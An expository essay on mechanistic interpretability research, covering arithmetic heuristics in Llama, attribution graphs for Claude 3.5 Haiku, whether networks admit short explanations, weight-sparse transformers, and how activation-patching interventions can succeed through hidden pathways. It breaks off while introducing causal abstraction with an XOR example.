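Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four general-purpose language models do the arithmetic they learned from ordinary text, focusing on Llama3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. They patched activations from problems such as "21 + 17 =" into runs on others such as "226 − 68 =" and measured how much each component changed the answer. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the second half of the network raise the score of the right answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every component held at its average.

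About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for each of the four basic operations, which makes 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. Most of them follow a simple rule. One is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. The answer to 226 − 68 is 158, so this neuron raises the scores of the right answer and 30 wrong ones. A neuron that favoured results ending in 8 would also raise the scores of many wrong answers, but only 158, 168 and 178 would benefit from both. With enough of these overlapping effects, the right answer usually ends up with the highest total, without any single neuron having to be able to subtract.

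Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They defined types of rule by hand and wrote an algorithm that sorted 91% of the 3,200 neurons into them. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The model often still answered correctly because each problem draws on several types. Accuracy fell further when they switched off the neurons relevant to a particular problem. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published snapshots from its training, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every snapshot tested.

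Someone who has read the study can say which kinds of neuron will help with a new problem, and so which ones to disable, but not whether the model will get it right. When Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 failures with 50 successes, the failures had more relevant neurons, although the researchers had thought that having too few might cause failure. In the failures, the neurons' combined push toward the correct answer was slightly weaker. Checking this for a new problem means adding up all the neurons' contributions, which is what the model does anyway.

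A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is far easier to understand than a trigonometric identity, but the combined effect of many such neurons is too complicated to follow. "Many overlapping rules of thumb" is an accurate summary, but nobody could use it to work out that 226 minus 68 is 158. The team also concede that their rule types reflect what people find easy to recognise. When they manually inspected neurons that the algorithm could not classify, they found no clear pattern.

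### Tracing one answer through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model produces a single answer, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024 that current models far surpass. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

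Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so the team first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement for Haiku, called a cross-layer transcoder, has up to 30 million features. Training pushes it to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with few features active at a time, about 235 per token in the largest version. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. People label the features by looking at text that activates them.

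The copy is far from exact. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the version with replaced MLPs agreed with the original about the next token only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds back whatever the transcoder got wrong, in the form of "error nodes" that affect other nodes but have no explanation themselves. They also record where the attention heads attended in the original run and hold those patterns fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

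effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Adding up the effects that arrive at a feature gives its total input, so one can trace any activation back to its sources.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A pruning algorithm drops the nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and the explanation scored 0.87 for completeness, while the standard setting left 55 nodes and the score was 0.70. Researchers then group nodes with related roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. The boxes in the published diagrams are these groups.

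*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses the graphs for a series of case studies. In one, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". To test this in the model itself, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the route through Texas is only part of the mechanism.

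For 36 + 59, some features in Haiku respond to a sum near 92 and others to a sum ending in 5, and together they favour 95. These are narrow rules, as in Llama, but the graph also shows how they feed into one another. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, and the team warn against reading much into such patterns.

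Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies come from that quarter, and even there they believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the main steps within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two.

Some of the failures follow from how the graphs are made. Each graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it cannot show why a head attended to one word and not another. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the choice to a feature active on option B, but not to anything that picked out 1945 as correct. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace where the refusal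 came from.

A bigger transcoder copies the model more closely, but its features tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore stand for several more specific features that a person had grouped together. The copy also becomes less reliable over longer chains of steps. When the team made the same change in the copy and in the model, the effects agreed fairly well one layer later but agreed less in the layers after that.

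Lindsey and colleagues conclude that describing the model's mechanisms faithfully would apparently require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and their diagrams are readable because they omit so much.

### Must a short description exist?

Better tools might one day make these graphs as clear as the cosine formula, as happened with modular multiplication, but there may also be no short description to find. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, lean towards the second view. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network also contains millions of weights that reflect its data, and the data come from a complicated world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no principle would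 let anyone deduce this. A network that matches people on a broad range of tasks must store many such facts.

Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player with three rules need never lose. People have long tried to write down what makes a strong Go player and have largely failed. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, so a rule that eliminated half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. The rules of good play also have a long tail, so any short list of them leaves out much of the skill. Similarly, as of 2019, engineers could not readily compress image classifiers below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the compressed versions either.

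They advise studying how networks and brains learn, since the rules of learning are compact. They offer this as a conjecture and allow that someone may yet invent an intermediate language in which people could describe a trained network and even write one directly.

The argument is about everything a network knows, whereas interpretability researchers usually ask about one behaviour. Facts about balloons are like dictionary entries, too numerous to compress to a page but easy to understand one at a time. Llama's arithmetic is harder to understand. Although it is one behaviour, in a subject with short and exact rules, its mechanism involves thousands of neurons that make sense only in combination.

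Hendrycks and Hiscott make a related argument from size in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If compression of more than a billion to one were possible, they reason, one could probably build a vastly smaller model that did the same work. Researchers can shorten an explanation by keeping only the main features, but this leaves out the unusual cases, which much of a model's complexity exists to handle and where the risks often lie. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Over several months, the researchers found a group of components for one task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

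An explanation does not have to replace the model, so the comparison of sizes is a weaker objection than it seems. An explanation of why Haiku says "Austin" can leave out what Haiku has stored about balloons. The objection about unusual cases is harder to answer, because Nikankin and colleagues had a good account of the rules in Llama and still could not use it to identify the problems that Llama gets wrong.

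Those who expect short descriptions to exist point out that networks generalise. The modular addition network trained on about 3,800 pairs and then got nearly all of the remaining 8,900 right. It couldn't have looked those answers up in a stored table of the training pairs, and guessing would have succeeded once in 113 tries. The network must have found a regularity, which can be described more briefly than the full table of answers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review two versions of this idea: that learning is a kind of compression of the training data, and that training favours simple functions. They think both are probably on the right track. But they list as an open problem whether networks minimise some measure of complexity, and which one, because researchers have established the tendency precisely only in very specific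 settings.

Even if the idea is right, a mechanism shorter than the full table may still be far too long for a person to follow. There are about 500,000 additions in which both numbers and the result lie between 0 and 1,000. A set of 3,200 rules of thumb is much shorter than a table of those additions, but it is still more than anyone can follow. Generalisation is a good reason to expect a network's behaviour to be compressible, but a much weaker reason to expect that people can understand the compressed version.

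Simon and colleagues put their hopes in a theory of training that deals mostly in aggregate quantities, as physics does for systems with many particles. They compare this theory to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as still largely qualitative, to biology. Such a theory could succeed completely without explaining how a particular model adds two numbers. In that respect it resembles what Lillicrap and Kording recommend, although they doubt that the physics of gases is a good model for brains, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable while every brain cell may be different.

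Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, bring brevity and unusual cases into one equation. It comes from a principle called minimum description length, which compares theories by counting bits:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The corrections are whatever one has to add to an explanation to recover the model's actual behaviour. "Llama uses overlapping rules of thumb" is a very short explanation that needs an enormous list of corrections. Leaving unusual cases out of an explanation shortens it but lengthens the corrections. Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a limit on acceptable error and then looking for the shortest explanation within it. They also argue that rearranging a network into simpler parts, without changing what it computes, leads to shorter explanations. But this argument assumes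 explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people could understand what matters in a network, so it cannot be evidence for that conjecture.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a network that is more likely than an ordinary one to have a short description. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

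They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of performance when every other node was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

In Python, a piece of text can start with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind. The circuit that predicts the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit alone does the task almost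 perfectly, and removing its nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact made performance collapse.

The circuit that determines how to close a list inside another list has seven nodes and four connections. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but two among a hundred average 0.02, so this description predicts that the network will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and the full network did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability whose circuits nobody had analyzed.

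That is as much as anyone could ask of an explanation, but Gao and colleagues spent about a day of work on each circuit, and they chose the three they interpreted because they seemed simple. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the team do not expect them ever to match the leading models. At a given size, sparser models are easier to read but less capable. Making the models larger eases this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still an unsolved problem.

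The comparison at equal ability suggests that much of the complexity in ordinary networks comes from how people train them rather than from the tasks, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect simplicity to require some sacrifice. It is unclear what this means for models already in use. Gao and colleagues have started to train sparse models as translations of existing dense ones, with a pair of mappings at each layer to convert activations in both directions. The results are preliminary, and people can learn about the dense model from the sparse one only where the two match.

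A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applies the approach to single weights. A weight can play different roles in several circuits, so explaining its role in one may not explain it fully. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, that would make almost any result look good, so the fraction of nonzero weights that can be explained is more informative.

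### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If a good explanation saves work, one can try to measure how much. Gross and colleagues (2024) did so in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by proving that small transformers reach at least a certain accuracy at finding the largest number in a list.

Suppose the lists contain four numbers, each from 0 to 63. One could run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists and count the right answers, which is a valid proof and requires no understanding. Someone who knows that an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to could instead check how the head weights each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, check that it copies each number correctly, and derive a minimum accuracy for all the lists at once. If the explanation is wrong or leaves too much out, the guarantee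 will be weak, perhaps only 30% accuracy for a network that is nearly always right.

The amount of computation in the proof measures how much the explanation simplifies, and the strength of the guarantee measures how faithful it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can grade causal explanations from any source. An opaque circuit of 4,000 connections would score badly, because if the only way to use it is to run it, the proof has to go through every input. But the method doesn't test human comprehension, since a computer checks the proof, and a short proof could rest on a fact about the weights that no one understands.

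Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding of the network leads to shorter proofs. Their transformers had only one layer and no MLPs, but part of the proof was still hard to shorten. The work also gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle to their proofs was "compounding structureless errors", small deviations from the explanation that follow no describable pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each deviation. If the right answer leads by 3 points and there are four unexplained deviations of up to 1 point each, they could add up to 4 and erase that lead, so the proof fails. In practice the deviations might nearly always cancel out. The researchers suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee and estimating what typically happens. This would make results easier to obtain but would no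 longer rule out a rare failure.

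## Can an intervention succeed for the wrong reason?

A patch can produce the predicted output even if the network doesn't normally use the patched activations as the researcher supposed. The intervention itself may have switched on a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. People who can follow a mechanism, such as the formula for modular addition, can also check it by reasoning, but when the mechanism is opaque, interventions are their only evidence.

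### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes in a number x, computes three hidden units and puts out one number:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

The network copies its input, x, to its output through the third unit. The first unit also holds x, but its output weight is zero, so changing the unit's value has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output, but its value is zero on every input.

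Suppose the input is 1, which makes the hidden units (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches in activations from a run on 3, where the hidden units are (3, 0, 3). Replacing the third unit gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3, as it should. Replacing the first gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Replacing the second changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs.

Researchers also patch along directions, replacing only the amount of activation that lies along the chosen one. Take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which points equally along the first two units. The run on 1 has an activation of 1/√2 along it, and the run on 3 has 3/√2. The patch adds the difference:

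(1, 0, 1) + (2/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 1, 1)

output = 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3

The output is what the researcher would get by replacing the third unit, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which does not affect the output, and added half of it to the second unit, whose output weight of 2 made up for the halving. No input could produce the state (2, 1, 1). Replacing the first two units completely would instead give (3, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Patching a direction can therefore change the output even when patching all the units that make it up does not.

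### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which other researchers had introduced earlier in 2023. It uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model behave as if a chosen variable had changed. Here the variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name, John, comes first, and changing the opening names to "Mary and John" puts it second. The right answer is "Mary" either way, but a patch that reverses the position signal should make the model answer "John".

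In the 2022 circuit, this signal passes from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them and seems to contribute little, but DAS still found a direction among its neurons. Patching that direction cut the logit difference by 46.7% on average, while patching the whole MLP, which contains the direction, raised it by 8%.

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations don't affect anything later. Part of the direction lay in those dimensions, like the first unit in the small network. Patching along that part alone necessarily had no effect. But when Makelov and colleagues removed it and patched along the rest, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

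A direction that DAS found in the residual stream after layer 8 held up much better. Patching it cut the logit difference by 140.7%, so the average logit for "John" ended up higher than the one for "Mary". Removing the part that the name movers cannot read only lowered the reduction to 127.5%. The team also ran the search on an MLP with random weights and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the real MLP. That effect must have depended on where the layer sits in the network, because a random layer has learned nothing.

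In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For 40 pairs of facts, they searched MLP layers for a direction that would replace one answer with the other, for example making "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Rome", the answer for the Colosseum. Such directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore. Patching the whole MLP layer also did almost nothing.

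Researchers had found earlier that they could change a fact in a model by making a small edit to one layer's weights, even in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues proved that for each patch along a direction, there is a weight edit with the same effect on that layer's output at the patched token. If the patch can work through a hidden pathway, so can the edit, so a successful edit does not show where the model stores the fact.

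There is reason to expect hidden pathways in transformers in general. Wherever two components communicate through the residual stream, the MLPs between them also receive the signal, and their neurons usually preserve it. The MLPs' output weights can also write in almost any direction, including the one that the later component reads. An MLP can therefore meet the conditions for the illusion without taking part in the task. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything at a given position passes through it, and not relying on the effect on the output alone.

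### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop DAS, responded within months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They hold that such patches simply reveal facts about how networks represent things. They argue that the test for illusions, which removes the ignored part of a direction and patches again, would also classify good explanations as illusions.

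Their example is the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching its value from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1 gives an output of 5. The unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with the second part alone gives an output of only 1.8, so the third unit would count as an illusion too.

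This calculation leaves the shortened vector with length about 0.45, but patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does (1, 1, 0)/√2. The network's only output depends on only one direction, so patching along that direction always gives the expected answer. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test separates good explanations from bad ones.

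Wu and colleagues have a better argument in the geometry. Activations naturally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, and a direction that captures a real variable may well include some of that variation. There is also more than one way to describe the small network. Its output is the sum of three contributions:

x along (1, 1, 0)/√2, −x along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and x from the third unit

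The first two routes normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. On this description, the suspicious direction is a real route whose effect something else usually cancels. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the routes is artificial in their small example, but reply that in GPT-2 the equivalent description would have to mix an MLP's activations with signals that bypass the MLP. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain a pair of routes that cancel perfectly.

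The two sides also disagree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues prefer interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of matched interventions on which the network's output agrees with the proposed algorithm's. The MLP direction scored 4.2%, compared with the roughly 85% they had seen in a study of another model, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the favoured name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

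That is true, but GPT-2 usually favours the right name on this task by about 33 to 1. Cutting the logit difference by 46.7% reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a lot for one direction in one layer. The reply's follow-up experiments also suggest that a low IIA doesn't mean a component is irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues tested the attention heads of layer 8 one at a time, each scored 0%, including two that belong to the 2022 circuit. These heads share the signal, so none of them can flip the answer alone.

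Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the search could succeed by finding any way to make the model output "Rome", even one unrelated to how the model looks up locations. In the conference version, which DAS developer Atticus Geiger co-authored, they acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The IOI result does not have this weakness, because the team tested that direction on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

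Everyone in this dispute accepts that patching the MLP direction changes GPT-2's output, but this cannot by itself establish that GPT-2 uses the direction to compute where the names are.

### Activations outside the natural range

The state (2, 1, 1) was a warning sign because no input produces it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such states are and when they matter.

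It is hard to patch a network's activations without producing ones that do not occur naturally. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues proved that with enough patches this happens for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also tested three published methods, including DAS and sparse autoencoders, and in each case the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves.

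An intervention that produces unusual values inside a network often does no harm. If the change lies in directions that don't affect later layers, the rest of the calculation is unchanged. Later layers may also depend only on whether a value is positive or negative, in which case an unusual value with the right sign has the same effect as an ordinary one.

To show how an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if its three hidden units add up to more than zero. One natural example of class A activates only the first unit, at 0.25, and another activates only the second, at 0.5. Two natural examples of class B activate none. They then used mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the two classes' average activations to an example. This moved both class B examples into class A. In one, the first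 unit came on at 0.25, as in a natural example of class A. In the other, only the third unit came on, at 0.5, though it is inactive in all four natural examples. Anyone looking only at the outputs would have counted both as successes for the same explanation.

One possible safeguard is to move the patched activations back to the nearest point between the natural examples of class A. The third unit then stops activating, which removes the false success. But this also removes the other success, because the point halfway between the two class A examples scores zero.

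A patch can also have a delayed effect. In an extended version of the network, the activity that the patch adds to the third unit leaves the answer at A in some contexts but changes it to an unrelated class C in others. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible.

Grant and colleagues propose penalising unnatural activations while searching for a direction. If a patch is meant to change one variable and leave the others alone, the researcher averages natural activations that already have the intended values. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones with no loss of accuracy. In a small artificial network, directions found with the penalty also generalised better to classes that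 the search had not used. But the penalty discourages harmless departures from natural activations as much as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell them apart.

### Steering along a curve

Another approach is to keep the intervention among natural activations throughout. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the seven averages form a loop, with the days in order. Ordinary steering from Tuesday to Friday follows a straight line across the inside of the loop, where natural activations do not occur. Wurgaft and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the activations along it.

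The model's probability shifted steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Around the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer of the right kind. The team found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. For ages, distances between the model's natural outputs had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the curve, but only 0.36 with straight-line distances.

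They also ran the experiment in reverse, specifying a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search found nearly the same curve. This is better evidence than the steering alone, because the search wasn't constrained to stay near natural activations. But to draw the original curve, the researchers had to know which values to average over, which is easy for days of the week but impossible for a property of text that nobody has a concept for. Natural-looking outputs also don't guarantee that the model produced them in its usual way.

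### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Until 2026 nobody could measure how well any of these precautions work, because researchers do not know which successful patches in a real network are genuine. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by building hidden pathways into four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each version of a model received 24 extra units, which compute

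activity = max(0, signal − threshold)

The signal is the amount of activation along some direction in a later layer. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the highest signal that any of their test prompts produced. The units therefore stay inactive on all those prompts and do not change the model's answers, but an intervention that pushes the signal past the threshold activates them. To test whether a successful intervention depended on the planted units, one switches them off and checks the answer again. If it reverts, the intervention worked through the wrong mechanism.

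Liu and Chen carried out 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and several forms of DAS. The two tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

They planted four kinds of pathway. In the simplest, the new units directly influence the answer. In two others, the new units drive one existing neuron or 64 of them, often far beyond their usual activity. The kind that is hardest to detect spreads its influence over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

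Liu and Chen scored each detection method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. For example, if two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 5, and two genuine ones score 1 and 4, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher suspicion scores.

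The obvious way to detect a wrong-mechanism success is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. On the gender task, two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and all kinds of pathway, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change to the activation can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own pathway often takes a larger one. Treating small distances as the warning sign instead would not be reliable either, because AUROCs on the "is" or "are" task ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

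The detector that Liu and Chen propose looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of activity on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention with every neuron clamped to its range and see how much of the decision is lost:

score = (logit difference − logit difference with clamping) / typical natural logit difference

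The logit difference here is positive when it favours the answer the intervention produced, and negative scores count as zero. If an intervention gives a difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and natural prompts typically give 3, the score is 1. A change that later layers don't use scores zero, however far from natural it is.

| Detector | Task | Pathways with neurons out of range | Pathways with every neuron in range |
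|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural activations | he/she | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 |
| Distance from natural activations | is/are | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping each neuron | he/she | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 |
| Clamping each neuron | is/are | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Correcting combinations, then clamping | he/she | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 |
| Correcting combinations, then clamping | is/are | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

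The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models. Clamping does well when a pathway drives neurons out of range, but this is nearly guaranteed, since clamping prevents that. Liu and Chen treat those results as a sanity check. When every neuron stays in range, clamping often does little better than chance.

The last detector in the table first replaces each later layer's activity with the nearest pattern consistent with similar natural activations, and then clamps. This helps with in-range pathways in both Pythia models, and in Qwen on the "is" or "are" task. On the gender task it scores only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where none of the detectors is reliably better than chance. Repeating a single configuration on a different GPU moved some AUROCs by as much as 0.21, so only the averages deserve much weight.

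### What a search finds when a shortcut exists

DAS searches for whatever changes the output most effectively, and a planted pathway is often the easiest way to do that. Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways that drive neurons out of range. On the gender task, between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions got most of their effect from those pathways. On the other task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, which has a strong natural signal for that task, but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

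The researchers also barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. On the gender task in GPT-2, this restricted search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples, and every success relied mainly on a planted pathway. Someone who did not know about the planted pathways could have reported these successes as evidence of a second natural mechanism.

With the ordinary search, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied on the pathways from nearly 100% to under 5% in GPT-2 on the gender task. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the restricted search, which could not use the model's own route, the penalty made successes rarer, but at least 92% of those that remained still relied on the pathways. Liu and Chen tried the penalty only on GPT-2.

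### How often does it happen in ordinary models?

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the unmodified models, because planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a whole natural margin. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and unrestricted DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and almost none in Qwen.

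Restricted searches gave less uniform results. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded the direction that DAS had already found, along with only the most prominent direction of variation or the top four. The search often succeeded, but none of its successes depended on out-of-range activity. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can spread over many directions, so a search that excludes the main ones may still find part of it.

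In Qwen, about 30% of the restricted search's successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 with one direction of variation excluded, and 47 of 155 with four). With 32 excluded, only 2 of 55 did. On the gender task, the share was between 12% and 14% with one or four directions excluded, and on IOI there were no cases. All of these successes came from patches at the final token in layer 20 that pushed normally active neurons too far. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Clamping can also exaggerate how much a decision depends on unusual activity, since later layers may compensate for the clamping, much as GPT-2's backup name movers do after an ablation.

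The low figures for ordinary interventions could miss many wrong-mechanism successes. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 identified 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could entirely miss a hidden pathway that ran through attention heads or earlier words.

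## Is there only one correct mechanistic explanation?

Even an intervention that avoids hidden pathways can fail to show which algorithm a network follows, because different algorithms can give identical answers. Exclusive or (XOR) is a simple example. Given two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute it as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a".

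| a | b | a or b | both | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps keep different information. "A or b, but not both" has the same intermediate values for the inputs 0,1 and 1,0, so after the first step you can't tell which input was on. You can with "a without b, or b without a", but it has the same intermediate values for 0,0 and 1,1. One might therefore expect to learn which method a network uses by looking inside it.

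### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a test. The claim is that an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always have the same effect. Take a network with two hidden units:

first unit = a + b

second unit = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

output = first unit − 2 × second unit

An output above 0.5 counts as 1. Someone who suspects the network computes "a or b, but not both" begins by proposing where each step happens, for instance "a or b" in the first unit and "both" in the second. Researchers call this proposal an alignment.

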